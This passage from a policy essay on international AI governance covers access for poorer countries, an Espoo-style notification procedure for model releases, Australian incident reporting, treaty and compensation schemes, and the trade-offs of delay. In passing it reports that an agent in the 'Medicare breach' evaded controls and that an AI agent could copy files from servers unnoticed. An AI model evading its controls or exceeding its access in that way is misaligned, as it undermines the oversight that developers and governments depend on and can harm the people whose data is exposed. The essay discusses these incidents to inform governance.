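Many poorer countries have asked for access to AI as much as for protection from it. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. India made access and development central to the international AI summit it hosted in February 2026. The commitments governments made there were voluntary, so a country that didn't get what it hoped for could not enforce them.

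Stauffacher describes what useful access might involve. Most countries can't afford to train a frontier model, but they could adapt open models to their own languages, legal systems, farming and health services at a fraction of the cost. Neighbouring countries could share a computing centre. Development banks could pay to maintain free models such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities released with its training data and methods. Donated computers would achieve little without reliable electricity, connectivity or engineers, so he wants donors to fund all of these together.

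He expects most governments to reject a binding treaty on AI risks unless it gives them access to the technology, because otherwise the countries that already had it would seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were promised peaceful nuclear technology in return. Many in the Global South think the nuclear powers never fully kept their promise. A similar promise on AI would be more believable if the funding came first.

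This account of what poorer countries need is plausible, but an advocate in Geneva wrote it, so it is weaker evidence of what people in those countries would themselves ask for. A government may want cheap computing for its ministries while call-centre workers want protection for their jobs, and hearing only from governments would miss that disagreement.

### A model release under the Espoo procedure

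The steps in the Espoo Convention show what a fuller hearing for outsiders might require, although the convention doesn't cover software. Suppose an American company plans to release a model on 1 September. In early July, its testers find that the model can break into records software that hospitals use in 60 countries.

| Step | Under the Espoo Convention | For the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
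| Trigger | A listed project is likely to cause significant harm abroad | The model passes a size threshold, or testers find a dangerous ability |
| Notification | The state of origin tells each affected state | The United States tells all governments, with a specific warning to the 60 |
| Document | An assessment that covers harm, alternatives and unknowns | A report on the tests, the safeguards and options such as a limited release |
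| Comment | People in the affected area, on equal terms with the home public | Hospitals, patients' groups and security experts in any country |
| Decision and reply | Officials take due account of comments and send reasons to the affected state | The company or a regulator decides and publishes replies to the main objections |
| Follow-up | New information, and monitoring if a government asks for it | Incident reports, and fresh notice when the model changes substantially |

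The trigger is the easiest step to borrow. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Stauffacher would set an international threshold 10 to 100 times higher and also require evidence that the model can do much more than earlier ones. He wants regular reviews because a threshold based only on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it.

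Deciding when the duty to notify should apply is more difficult. The Medicare agent caused trouble during training, so notice just before release would have come too late. Notice would have to come before a developer gives a powerful experimental agent access to the internet, and perhaps before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

There is also no obvious neighbour to notify. In this example, 60 countries are at particular risk because of the hospital software, but the same ability might work on other software, and a criminal could attack from anywhere. Telling every government is simple enough with a list of contacts, but most governments would then get a long series of warnings about models in general, with no indication of what to do, and might stop reading them.

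The document could itself be dangerous, because a full description of the weakness would help hospitals defend themselves but also help anyone who wanted to attack them, including some of the governments on the list. The company could give the technical details first to the software's maker, so it can fix the flaw, and to a few trusted testing institutes. Everyone else would get a summary of the danger and instructions for installing the fix. This is a sensible compromise, but most outsiders would be commenting on a risk they couldn't fully examine.

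Public comment would take too long for a single release. Britain gave Germany 12 weeks to comment on Hinkley Point. If the AI company allowed the same time from 15 July, comments would close on 7 October, more than five weeks after the planned release. People could instead comment once a year on the company's rules for releasing models, such as which abilities it will withhold and what tests a model must pass. They would have time to read a translation, and their objections could affect many releases. They would still have no say over a particular model with an unexpected ability.

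Giving foreigners the same opportunity to comment as the home public wouldn't help much, because Americans themselves have no general right to comment before a company releases a model. The Espoo Convention works as well as it does because most of its members already consult their own people about large projects.

It also assumes that a public authority approves the project. In the United States, developers can generally release a model without a permit, so there may be no official decision for the government to explain. The host state could introduce a licence, or it could leave the decision with the company and require it to publish replies. A licence would give outsiders a clearer decision to object to, but it would also give more power to a government they can't vote for, which may care more about beating its rivals than about hospitals abroad.

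Developers may also change a model after release, connecting it to new tools or retraining it every few weeks, so treating each update as a new project would be unworkable. Governments applied the Convention's rule for major changes to extending the life of old reactors. Under a similar rule for AI, fresh notice might be needed only when an update adds a dangerous ability or removes an important safeguard. Open-weight models are harder to deal with because their developers publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone can copy and alter them, and no one can recall all the copies.

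### Reporting incidents

Telling people quickly when something goes wrong is less ambitious than consulting them beforehand, but it avoids many of these problems. A report concerns a specific incident, usually with an identifiable victim, and doesn't require the developer to delay a release.

Australia has gone furthest in this direction since the Medicare breach. The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government then went further, promising a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models, break its safety rules or don't report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It expects to introduce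 a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notification was currently voluntary.

The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This would give developers a reason to look for problems before an incident. But harsh penalties for those that report an incident could discourage reporting, since the developer is often the only party that knows about it. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties. This seems justified even if some companies are punished less as a result, provided it doesn't protect those that ignored obvious dangers.

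The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Australians therefore still don't know exactly how government agencies judged their own failures.

If a small country passed the same law, developers might ignore it. OpenAI has an incentive to keep its Australian customers, but losing a Pacific island state with 20,000 people might barely affect it. An international agreement could help by making the host state responsible for passing on reports. Governments adopted such an agreement for nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after Chernobyl. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to quickly tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to keep sending them relevant information. Each member names a contact point that is available at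 all times.

A similar contact list for AI would cost little and might have saved most of the nine days that Australian officials lost. Stauffacher proposes common formats for incident reports, so that a ministry with two security specialists could read reports from any developer the same way. He would make this cooperation voluntary so that governments can start without waiting for a treaty. The Medicare case suggests that voluntary reporting can improve after a public scandal, but that a company may report very poorly before one.

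A treaty on nuclear accidents is easier to verify than one on AI would be, because radiation monitors in other countries can detect a large release even if the responsible government doesn't report it. Swedish workers detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet Union announced the accident. An AI agent can copy files from a server without anyone abroad noticing, so an agreement on AI would need some independent check on developers' searches for such incidents.

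### A narrow treaty on extreme risks

Stauffacher would limit binding international rules to loss of human control over the most advanced systems and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. His model is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. They left most other banking decisions to each country. For AI, countries would likewise keep control over matters such as content, data and industrial policy.

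A narrow treaty is easier to negotiate, and it deals with the harms where compensation would help least. If a model puts everyone on Earth at risk, limits on what developers may do are more valuable than a right to send them comments. The rules would also depend on what a system can do, not who built it, so they would apply equally to American, Chinese and European companies.

But a narrow treaty would leave out most of what people outside the host states have complained about so far. It wouldn't help artists with copyright or call-centre workers with their jobs. Even the Medicare breach might fall outside it, because the agent evaded controls but did little damage. Governments could reasonably accept these gaps in return for protection against a catastrophe, as long as they don't treat the treaty as a substitute for incident reporting.

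The treaty would also need the consent of the host states. The partial ban on nuclear tests shows that rivals can agree when a limited deal serves them both, though it took years of negotiations and a crisis that frightened them. Inspectors would have to check data centres and perhaps the models inside them, and companies and armed forces would resist these inspections. Stauffacher adds that military use of commercial data centres, and the spread of capable models onto smaller devices, could make such rules harder to apply later.

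### Compensation across borders

A compensation scheme would help people whom notice and treaties had not protected. Suppose criminals use the imagined model to shut down a hospital in Ghana, and the hospital loses $2 million. It could sue the developer in California, but the developer would blame the criminals, the maker of the records software and the hospital's failure to install an update. The lawsuit might cost more than the hospital lost.

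Space law offers one way to avoid this. Under a 1972 convention, the state that launches an object pays for damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault and a private company built it. A Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. Applied to AI, this rule would give host states a financial reason to supervise their developers. But only governments can claim under the convention, and victims would depend on their government to act for them, as Bhopal's victims did. A victim whose government didn't want to upset the United States might get nothing.

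The international funds for oil spills are a better model in this respect. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into them, and victims such as fishermen can claim directly from the funds when the shipowner's liability doesn't cover the damage. If frontier developers with $100 billion in combined revenue paid 0.1 per cent of it each year, an AI fund would receive $100 million annually, enough to cover 50 attacks as costly as the one on the Ghanaian hospital. One very large incident could use up the money, as happened with the Marshallese Tribunal's awards, so developers would need to be required to refill the fund.

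It would still be hard to prove that AI caused the damage. The captain of a leaking tanker can rarely deny that the oil came from his ship, whereas investigators of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used, or whether it made any difference. A developer that runs the model on its own computers should have records of the attack, but there may be none if a criminal runs an open-weight model on a laptop. A fund could pay whenever AI probably contributed to the damage. However, it might then become general insurance against cybercrime, and careful developers would pay for careless ones. Linking each company's contribution to its safety record would reduce that unfairness.

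It makes sense for the scheme to start with incidents like the Medicare breach, where the developer's own agent did the damage and the developer has the records. It could expand if investigators learn to trace other kinds of harm.

### Delay, rivals and benefits

The best argument against consulting outsiders is that waiting can harm them too. According to Information Age, Australian officials took down several government websites for urgent repairs in October 2026 after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. If the researchers had waited three months for permission to use their tools, someone else might have found the flaws first. This is a good reason to keep consultation short, or to consult people on a company's general rules while testing continues, but it doesn't justify waiting a month to report a break-in.

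Developers also worry about their rivals. If American companies had to wait for foreign comments and Chinese companies didn't, outsiders might end up using models from the developers who listened to them least. Common rules would solve this only if both countries signed them and inspectors could check compliance. Until then, host states would probably accept duties that take little time, such as reporting incidents, more readily than duties that delay a release. Competition can also become an excuse for never consulting anyone, since developers will nearly always have a competitor somewhere.

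Unlike the people of Rongelap, most outsiders can also benefit from the technology that puts them at risk. A doctor in a poor country might use the same model that criminals use against her hospital. She might want the company to release it sooner, charge less for it or make it work better in her language. People within a country also disagree about whether AI is a risk or an opportunity. The Straits Times cited an August survey, conducted before the Australian government told the public about the Medicare breach, in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17 per cent saw it as an opportunity and 28 per cent were conflicted.

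These benefits are a reason not to give every country a veto, because one government could then deny a useful model to everyone else. They are a much weaker reason not to tell people about the risks or answer their questions. The doctor needs to know that the model can break into her hospital's records even if she decides to keep using it.
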